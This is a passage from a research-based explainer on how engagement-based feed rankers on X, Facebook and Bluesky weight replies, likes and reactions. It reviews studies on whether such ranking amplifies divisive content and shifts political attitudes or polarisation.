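A post's reach does not rise in proportion to its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times as many views. Doubling the score of a post already at the top of a feed changes nothing, while a small increase can lift a post that just missed the feed into it, where it may draw replies that make it more likely to be shown to later viewers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applied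 the multipliers, although the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input.

The weights also keep changing. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

JOPR found an August weight of 0.004 for each second the model predicts the viewer will spend looking at a post. The 2023 list has no such weight. If the prediction enters the sum as plain seconds, a predicted 30-second look adds 0.12, as much as the recipe's entire August score. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving such signals out, because people slow down to look at trashy posts they would never like or share.

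### Adjustments after the sum

X adjusts many scores before it sorts the posts. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. Bekavac and Mayer found this factor in the 2025 code as a default that X could override, along with a second factor of 0.75 for replies. A reply from an account the viewer did not follow therefore kept 56% of its score (0.75 × 0.75). JOPR reports that the August 2026 code still used 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

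Another adjustment stops one account from filling the feed. According to JOPR, an author's highest-ranked post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The share falls toward a minimum of 25%, and the part above that minimum halves with each post.

These factors can matter as much as the weights. Under the August weights, the hostile post scored 0.19 and the recipe 0.12. If the viewer doesn't follow the hostile post's author, the post's score falls to 0.1425 and it still ranks first. If the viewer follows the author and the feed already has a higher-scoring post from the same person, the score falls to 0.119 and the recipe ranks just above it.

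X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If the recipe came from such an author, it would score 0.27 and beat the hostile post even without a penalty. The weight multiplies the predicted chance of a reply, so a post that is unlikely to get a reply gains almost nothing.

JOPR describes several smaller changes. The software can move one post by a little-known author up to about fifteenth place to see how people respond. When a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the score of every post with a positive sum. Finally, it selects 50 posts and shows about 35, because the safety check will remove some. It may then rearrange posts to place advertisements beside content that X considers safe for brands.

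### Likes as a substitute for replies

Li and Gao think the formula's main fault is that it is a weighted sum, so any action can make up for any other at a fixed rate. They call this "engagement fungibility". Under the 2023 weights, a rise of 0.27 in the chance of a like adds as much to a post's score as a rise of 0.01 in the chance of a reply.

They divide actions into fast ones (likes and reposts), which take a click, and slow ones (replies and quotes), which require reading and writing. They consider slow actions better evidence that a post is worth seeing. A score that sums expected actions lets a post with many expected likes and reposts rank highly even if hardly anyone is expected to respond thoughtfully.

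Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources. From 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, they labelled the small share that linked to either a known low-credibility site or a mainstream news outlet. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46% of those on mainstream posts. They also proved that every scoring rule that trades one kind of engagement for another at a fixed rate orders posts exactly as some weighted sum would, so a platform cannot fix the problem by changing the weights.

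Their remedy is a gate that holds back a post's score until the model expects enough slow engagement:

S = (Σ w·p) × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S_slow is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A post whose S_slow is far above θ keeps nearly all of its score, a post exactly at θ keeps half, and a post far below θ loses most of its score if c is small.

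Li and Gao could not change X, so they built a small copy of the 2023 ranker, trained it on the election posts and tuned a simulation until it reproduced the pattern of replies on real posts. They then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts through each scoring rule 100 times. A typical post in the simulation received about 100 views. The gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to mainstream ones by about 38 views per post, while halving the reply weight slightly increased it. About three-quarters of 2,083 other sets of weights also favoured the low-credibility posts, and the August 2026 weights made no measurable difference.

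The paper's title overstates these results. Among the labelled posts, low-credibility ones received about a third as many views as mainstream ones, both on X and in the simulation. The gate widens that gap, so the study shows that a different formula would give low-credibility posts less exposure, but not that they spread faster than mainstream news under the present one.

The gate does not detect falsehood either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate did not push misleading posts down any more than the others. They got the same result for posts with Community Notes.

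Li and Gao acknowledge limits to their simulation. Their ranker predicts four actions from 18 facts about each post and its author, and they trained it on far less data than X has. They did not retrain it as the feed changed. The simulated users keep the same habits and publishers never adapt, so the simulation could not show whether publishers would learn to write posts just to get replies.

Replies are not always thoughtful. In the 2023 example, the hostile post earned 0.405 points from replies and the recipe earned 0.135. With a threshold of 0.2 and c at 0.1, the gate would leave the hostile post with 0.394 points and the recipe with 0.070. The hostile post's score would go from about twice the recipe's to more than five times as high. The gate may work against headlines that people share without reading, but it favors posts that start arguments.

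X seems to have run into the same weakness. According to Mick, its software now labels posts that push people to reply, and X says predicted replies then stop counting toward those posts' ranking. The switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X had turned it on.

### The loop between readers and rankings

A feed's ranking affects what people click, like and share, which in turn affects the next ranking. Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Francesco Sobbrio modelled this loop in *Crowding Out the Truth?* (2022). In their model, readers arrive one after another and see a ranked list of news items. They are more likely to click on an item if it is high in the list or fits what they already believe. Some also like or share what they read, and people with more extreme views do so more often. The ranker counts the clicks, gives extra weight to likes and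 shares, and reorders the list for the next reader.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Two articles cover the same story, one accurate and one misleading. Of every 100 readers, 80 are moderates who prefer the accurate article and 20 hold extreme views and prefer the misleading one. One in 20 moderates shares what they read, compared with one in two extreme readers. On the first day, the accurate article gets 80 clicks and 4 shares, and the misleading one gets 20 clicks and 10 shares.

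If a share counts the same as a click, the accurate article leads by 84 to 30. If a share counts as much as 15 clicks, the misleading article leads by 170 to 140 and moves to the top. On the second day, 20 of the moderates click on it only because it is at the top, and one of them shares it. The misleading article then scores 205 and the accurate one 105. The lead has grown from 30 points to 100, although no reader has changed their mind.

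Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio found that giving more weight to likes and shares can raise both engagement and misinformation on a platform. Personalisation can add to polarisation, because each group sees a list shaped by the clicks of like-minded people. The platform gains from the extra activity, so it has no commercial reason to stop this.

The model ranks posts by what people have already done, whereas X ranks them by what it predicts each viewer will do, so on X the feedback loop runs through the training data. If hostile posts appear near the top and draw replies, those replies enter the viewers' histories, which can lead X's model to predict more replies to similar posts. The loop doesn't have to keep getting stronger, because people also mute accounts or leave, and those actions enter the data too. Its strength on a real platform depends on how much a post's position affects whether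 readers click on it. The platform can measure this by shuffling posts for a few users, but outsiders mostly cannot.

### Facebook's turn to "meaningful social interactions"

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio had in mind a change to Facebook's feed that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018. The feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", by which he meant posts that friends and family would discuss, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but argued that the time would be more valuable to them.

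Facebook did not publish the weights. *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September 2021 from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were. The 30 to 1 ratio between substantial comments and likes is close to the 27 to 1 ratio between replies and likes in Twitter's 2023 formula.

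After Facebook's new ranking gave comments a high weight, Jonah Peretti, who ran the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, wrote to the company that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited an article about things white people say that had drawn thousands of angry comments. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the change in ranking. Both complaints came from people who had reasons to object to lost traffic, but they are consistent with the expected effect of a high weight on comments.

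In October 2021 *The Washington Post* used the same documents to report how Facebook had weighted emoji reactions. From 2017 Facebook gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Staff soon worried that this would favour posts that made people furious, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and in September 2020 set the angry reaction to zero, while giving "love" and "sad" the weight of two likes. In its tests, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

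That result differs from the experiments in which hiding toxic posts cut the time people spent on Facebook. Changing a weight is milder, because the posts remain available and only lose the extra points they earned from anger. The result also suggests that Facebook had been rewarding some anger without gaining activity from it, since removing the reward did not measurably reduce activity.

By January 2021 the company was describing a different way to set the weights. Several models predict what a user will do with each post, and their predictions may favor different posts, for instance when someone is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to share an article. Facebook (2021) explained that it settled such cases with surveys that asked people which actions they found meaningful and worth their time. The surveys could change how much comments counted in general, but they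 gave the ranker no way to distinguish a pleased reader's comment from a furious reader's.

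## Does engagement ranking favour divisive posts?

A formula that weights replies heavily can rank an insult above a recipe, but the example that showed this used invented probabilities. A real ranker's results depend on what people write, whom they follow and what they respond to. Researchers outside the platform can test a ranker by comparing the posts it picks for someone with the posts that person would have seen without it. The main difficulty is deciding what the feed would contain without the ranker.

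### Two feeds, rated by their readers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a website that pays people for online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of the ranked feed while a cover hid the page. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. The participant then rated all the posts, with the two feeds mixed together in random order. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

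For every post, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and said how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged how far the post leaned left or right and whether it expressed anger or hostility toward the other side, and said whether it changed their feelings about either side.

The ranked feed contained about as many political posts as the chronological feed, but they were angrier. Participants saw anger in 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed and 52% of those in the chronological feed. They saw out-group hostility in 44% of the ranked political posts and 37% of the chronological ones. The ranked posts also made them feel slightly worse about the opposing side and slightly better about their own.

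Across all posts, political or not, expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and partisanship and out-group hostility were each 0.24 higher. The standard deviation measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. Those feeds were mostly calm, so a small absolute change can look large when measured in standard deviations. On the scale participants used, from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "extremely", average anger was 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.54 in the ranked feed, where about three-quarters of posts expressed no anger.

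Participants reported feeling more of all four emotions, including happiness, with the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers bring people back.

Participants barely preferred Twitter's ranked feed to the chronological one. They rated its posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher when asked whether they wanted to see more like them, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranker made people spend more time on the platform. For political posts, they preferred the chronological feed, where they did not want 16% of the posts, compared with 22% of those the ranker chose.

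Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the main results held after correction for the number of tests. They had GPT-4, a language model, label some 25,000 of the posts, and its labels showed the same pattern. Their participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and 77% leaned left. Rating twenty posts one at a time for half an hour also differs from scrolling past them, and one session is too short to tell whether any change in feeling lasts.

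### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers used the ratings to build a third feed for each person. A post scored 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring posts of the twenty or so the person had rated, breaking ties at random.

This "stated preference" feed was much calmer than the engagement feed, but it contained fewer posts from the opposing side than either of the other feeds and more from the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's side fell, while hostility toward the reader's opponents hardly changed, appearing in 34% of the political posts in the engagement feed and 33% of those in the stated preference feed.

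Milli and colleagues then took half a point off any post that expressed out-group hostility. A hostile post that the reader wanted to see kept 0.5 points and still ranked above a post the reader was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of tied posts. Because many posts tied, it still cut the share of political posts hostile to the reader's opponents to 17%.

The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

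| Measure | Engagement feed | Stated preference feed | Stated preference with the hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group hostility | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

Both alternative feeds satisfied readers' stated wishes far better than the engagement feed, but this was almost inevitable because the same answers were used to choose the posts and to grade them. Each feed also drew on only about twenty posts, roughly half of which Twitter's ranker had already picked. A platform choosing from 1,500 candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome, or even more posts that flatter them.

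### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders who study Twitter cannot change its ranker. In the Bluesky experiment, published in *Nature* in May 2026, the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues built their own rankers. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of the most prolific and extreme accounts.

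The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most. According to Northwestern University, both were roughly 37% higher than in the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% higher after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a lower post-election figure of 57% for political posts alone. For comparison, nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky contained political language and 6% were toxic.

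The diversified feed reduced both outrage and toxic content before and after the election. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. A company would also want to know whether users of the diversified feed kept visiting as often and for as long.

The university's two accounts of the diversified feed differ. Northwestern says the feed also lowered the chance of toxic posts and raised the chance of constructive ones, while Kellogg Insight says it made no judgement about content and only reduced the influence of accounts that engagement ranking over-promotes. If the feed screened for toxicity, the screening itself caused some of the drop in toxic posts. If it did not, the result is more surprising and more useful, because a platform could make its feed less hostile without deciding which opinions are hostile.

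People with the engagement feed came to perceive more dislike of the other party among the accounts around them than people with the other feeds did. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but Northwestern and Kellogg Insight disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern says these users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight says they underestimated how tolerant others were.

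Participants did not post, like or share differently under the engagement feed, and hardly any of them engaged with divisive posts. A small, very active group supplied most of the reactions, and the formula used those reactions to show the posts to everyone else, rather than simply giving each person what that person clicked on. Because Bluesky's users lean left and the engagement feed was an imitation of commercial rankers, the percentages may not carry over to X or Facebook.

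### X's feed and its users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what X promotes with what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements scored the posts for the same values. The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and asked which values made a post more likely to reach For You.

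They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the values in the same order, −1 when one list reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X promoted. So X tended to pick out, from the accounts people followed, the posts that expressed values they cared about less. Posts about obeying rules, a secure society and tradition gained the most, and posts about caring for others and being dependable lost the most.

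A mismatch of values differs from divisiveness because the values a post expresses don't determine how hostile it is. A furious post can express concern for the poor, for example. The study therefore bears on whether engagement ranking serves people, and only indirectly on whether it favours hostile posts.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study by the same team, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Participants noticed the difference between the parties but not its size, since on average even Democrats thought X's choices were a very slight match for their values.

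Epstein and colleagues suspect that giving weight to replies promotes posts people object to. The posts that participants liked or reposted usually fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and among Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative (−0.07, against 0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats more often reply to posts they object to, and X gives replies a high weight, X will show them more of these posts, and they will reply again.

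The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65, too few to say much about the two parties separately. The study also did not change anyone's replies or feed, so it could not show that one causes the other.

Other explanations also fit. The most popular posts on X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a ranker that favours popular posts would suit Republicans better even if people in both parties replied in the same way. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the cause might be the supply of right-wing posts or how people in each party react, and he declined to guess which. The way the researchers measured the gap could also explain part of it. If X promoted tradition and security equally to everyone, people who rank those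 values low would show a mismatch and people who rank them high would not, whatever they had clicked on.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a separate audit, reports that the For You feed showed left-leaning users 80% more toxic content than the chronological Following feed did, but reports no significant difference for right-leaning users. An experiment could test whether replies to opponents cause this gap by running left- and right-leaning accounts that reply to opponents equally often.

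### Reactions, authors or the baseline

Hostile posts may do well in ranked feeds because people react to them, because authors have learned to write them, or because a chronological feed is an odd baseline for comparison. All three explanations can be true at once, but they have different remedies and can be distinguished with different evidence.

*Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress, in which people shared posts about the opposing side twice as often as posts about their own. The analysis itself, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), notes that this is a correlation and that the platforms' ranking algorithms may have contributed to it.

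The clearest test is to change the weight on one reaction and leave everything else alone, which X roughly did in July 2026. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote on X in August that ranking posts by predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger), and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. The company boosted predicted replies to posts by friends, and Bier said that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data and had an interest in reporting a success, but his account agrees with Facebook's experience after it stopped rewarding the angry reaction. Bier called the change a "15x" boost, though he may have meant the 15 points that the published code adds to the reply weight in such cases.

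People's posting habits cannot explain the gap that Milli and colleagues found, because both feeds drew on posts written by the same day. But those habits could make the gap understate the ranker's influence. If years of ranking have taught people to write angrier posts, the chronological feed contains those posts too, and the comparison misses that effect. It also misses the ranker's influence on whom people follow, since they found many of those accounts through the ranked feed. To measure the effect on what people write, researchers would have to follow authors before and after a change in the ranking formula, as Facebook's staff did informally with the Polish party that turned negative after 2018. The Bluesky experiment found no change in its participants' own posting, but it could not measure this effect either, because 2,000 people are too few to change which kinds of posts do well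 on Bluesky.

The baseline is a more serious problem, because a chronological feed is itself biased toward accounts that post often. In the 2023 data, the typical post in the chronological feed was an hour and a half old and had 39 likes, while the typical post in the ranked feed was 15 hours old and had 744 likes. News organisations post all day, so they filled much of the chronological feed. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones.

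Some of the apparent preference for anger could therefore come from the removal of dry headlines. The 16 news outlets that lost the most places had about 2,800 fewer posts in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, or 16% of the roughly 17,300 posts in each set. Readers saw some anger in 18% of all posts in the chronological feed and 26% in the ranked one. If none of the missing news posts expressed any anger, a rough calculation suggests that replacing them with typical posts from the rest of the feed would raise the angry share from 18% to 22%, about half of the difference. The true contribution of these outlets is probably smaller, because some news posts do come across as angry, but it isn't negligible.

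Elon Musk's posts also distorted the comparison. They appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a far bigger gain than any other account had. The technology newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had added code to boost him, which he denied. Any hostile posts among the extra ones would count as an effect of engagement ranking, even if they appeared only because Twitter had boosted his account.

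Better baselines reduce these problems. Epstein and colleagues compared only posts from accounts that each person followed, so strangers' posts could not affect the result. The stated preference feed drew on the same twenty posts as the chronological and engagement feeds. Its anger was only 0.11 standard deviations above the chronological feed's, compared with 0.47 for the engagement feed. Because people's own choices from the same posts were so much less angry, the age of posts and the links in them do not alone explain the engagement feed's anger. On Bluesky, the engagement feed was more hostile than both the chronological feed and another ranked feed.

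Milli and colleagues collected ten posts from each ranked feed, and those at the top were no angrier than those further down. If high engagement scores were closely linked to anger, the top posts should have been the angriest. But all ten had ranked above about 1,500 other candidates, so their scores may have been too close together for a difference to appear.

Together, these studies make it likely that engagement ranking moderately favoured divisive posts on Twitter in 2023 and on Bluesky in 2024, and that people's reactions were a large part of the reason. They are much weaker evidence about X since the reply change of July 2026, because all their data predates it.

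### What clicks and stated wishes each miss

Engagement ranking does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones, and in the Bluesky results a disproportionate share of clicks came from a vocal few. A feed can therefore be wrong about what people want, even if they never click on anything hostile.

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys, with good reason. People may tell a researcher that they want serious news because that is the respectable answer, then scroll past it. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked about single posts or the whole feed. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that belong in an ideal feed. But they thought about the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, and partly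 about what other people ought to see. Milli and colleagues collected a yes or no to each post, which cannot record a wish for balance. A person might want each of ten posts attacking the other party but not a feed made up of them.

Asking people about their values avoids judging posts one at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people set 19 sliders, one for each value, and software reordered their X feeds to match. On average, the new feed put 53% of pairs of posts in the same order as X's feed, barely above the 50% expected by chance (Kendall's τ = 0.06).

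Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankers do not reflect the values people want in their feeds. The better evidence for this is that people could usually recognise the feed built from their own settings, 73% of the time with one value switched on and 62% with several. The low overlap with X's order does not prove it on its own, since a random order would also agree with X's on about half of all pairs of posts.

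Value-based feeds could also show people only what they already approve of, as the stated preference feed did. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people value hearing from the other side. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and senior author of the study of X's feed, wants feeds that don't reward confrontation but also don't limit people to posts they agree with, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*. The half-point penalty for hostility is a crude example of this approach, and the researchers had to add it because the participants' answers would not have produced it.

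Platforms already rank posts using both engagement and what users say they want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and add those predictions to the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can bring people back more often, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it. But few people answer surveys or press a "show less" button, while everyone who opens the app leaves a record of what they watched and clicked, so engagement still decides most of the order.

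## Do ranked feeds change what people think?

When Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's two feeds, they asked people how each post made them feel right after reading it. Those answers cannot show whether a month of such posts changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave other users' feeds alone and survey both groups later. Most of these surveys measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and the other. People usually answer on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), so someone who gives their own party 70 and the other party 25 has a gap of 45.

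### Switching off parts of Facebook in 2020

The largest experiments of this kind took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when 17 academics worked with Meta's researchers. The academics had final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could refuse a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had steered the agenda enough to reduce the researchers' independence.

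Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led the most direct test of ranking. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, his team randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the normal one. Those given the chronological feed spent much less time on both apps, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

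Guess and his colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation did not change. They knew less about current events, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber", the idea that people grow more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 participants over the same three months, the altered feed pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software predicted shared the user's politics. On a typical day, a person with the normal feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A person with the altered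 feed saw 255, of which 92 were like-minded. Posts from the opposing side filled less than half of the gap, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

The researchers surveyed participants after the election on eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02, so this is strong evidence that the altered feed changed participants' attitudes very little over those weeks.

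Nyhan and colleagues caution against a broader conclusion. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so a big change to the feed was a small change to what that person heard about politics overall. The experiment could not undo years of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons, it only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

Another team in the project paid people to leave the platforms. It randomised 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The main group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while the comparison group logged off for only one week. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the economists who led the study, said the longer break did not change people's political attitudes or their belief in claims of electoral fraud, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

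### A comparison feed that changed midway

Facebook did not use its usual ranking algorithm for part of these experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his colleagues had not reported these changes. Their study compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed whose filtering of news sources became stricter partway through.

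The criticism applies most directly to the findings on misinformation. Guess's team had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's ranker protected users from bad information. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency measures had caused a 24% cut throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary ranker would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The real gap is probably larger than 22%, since the drop began around November 3, some 40 days into the 90-day experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

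Guess and his colleagues had written that their results might have differed under another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quoted this caveat but argued that it did not cover a comparison feed that changed during the study. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* report. The editor of *Science*, which published the paper, saw no need for a correction but said the journal cared how people cited the work before the 2024 election.

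The dispute weakens the finding on attitudes less than the finding on misinformation. If the emergency feed showed less harmful content than usual, people who left it avoided less of that content than they would have in an ordinary year, and the experiment would understate the ranker's effect on them. The deactivation study, which also found no effect on polarisation, is mostly free of this problem because it compared using Facebook with not using it and ended at about the time the drop began. But Meta has never published the exact timing of most of the 63 changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much any of the 2020 results depend on them.

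### Moving hostile posts up and down

The Meta experiments changed the order or sources of posts, regardless of what the posts said. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead targeted hostile content, without X's cooperation. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, is an early version of one that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Each time someone opened the For You feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight things, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged any post that showed at least four.

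The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged so that the researchers could record a baseline. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feeds of some of the 727 people in one test and added more flagged posts to the feeds of some of the 529 people in another. The others in each test kept their normal feeds for comparison.

Relative to their comparison groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party afterwards, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

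Each result is weak on its own. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing. But the two tests used separate groups, and feelings moved in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts were the cause. Participants gave similar answers to short questions inside the feed, and about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in the questions inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. Nobody measured how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

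Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment with the same technique. Their extension altered Facebook, Reddit and X for people who used them on a computer from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings and the others each got one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning and lowered insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

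Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because only three of the ten outcomes the team registered in advance changed significantly, and the final survey drew only 3,739 responses. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Still, the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction.

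Of the two most effective alternatives, described above, one reordered what was already in the feed and the other only added news. People who got the added news did not know more about current events, but they disliked the other side slightly less. They also reported worse experiences on the platforms than the comparison group. Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so a less polarising feed does not always reduce active time.

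### Turning X's algorithm on

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had used Facebook's ranked feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of turning an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American X users, about a quarter of whom had chosen the chronological Following feed, while the rest used the algorithmic For You feed. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample of 4,965 people included 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic one, so the study contained two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

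Turning the algorithm on moved people's views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration, inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the policy and news questions shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation did not change.

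Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, moving the same index by only 0.017 standard deviations. This experiment had three times as many people as the other, so it would easily have detected an equal shift back to the left.

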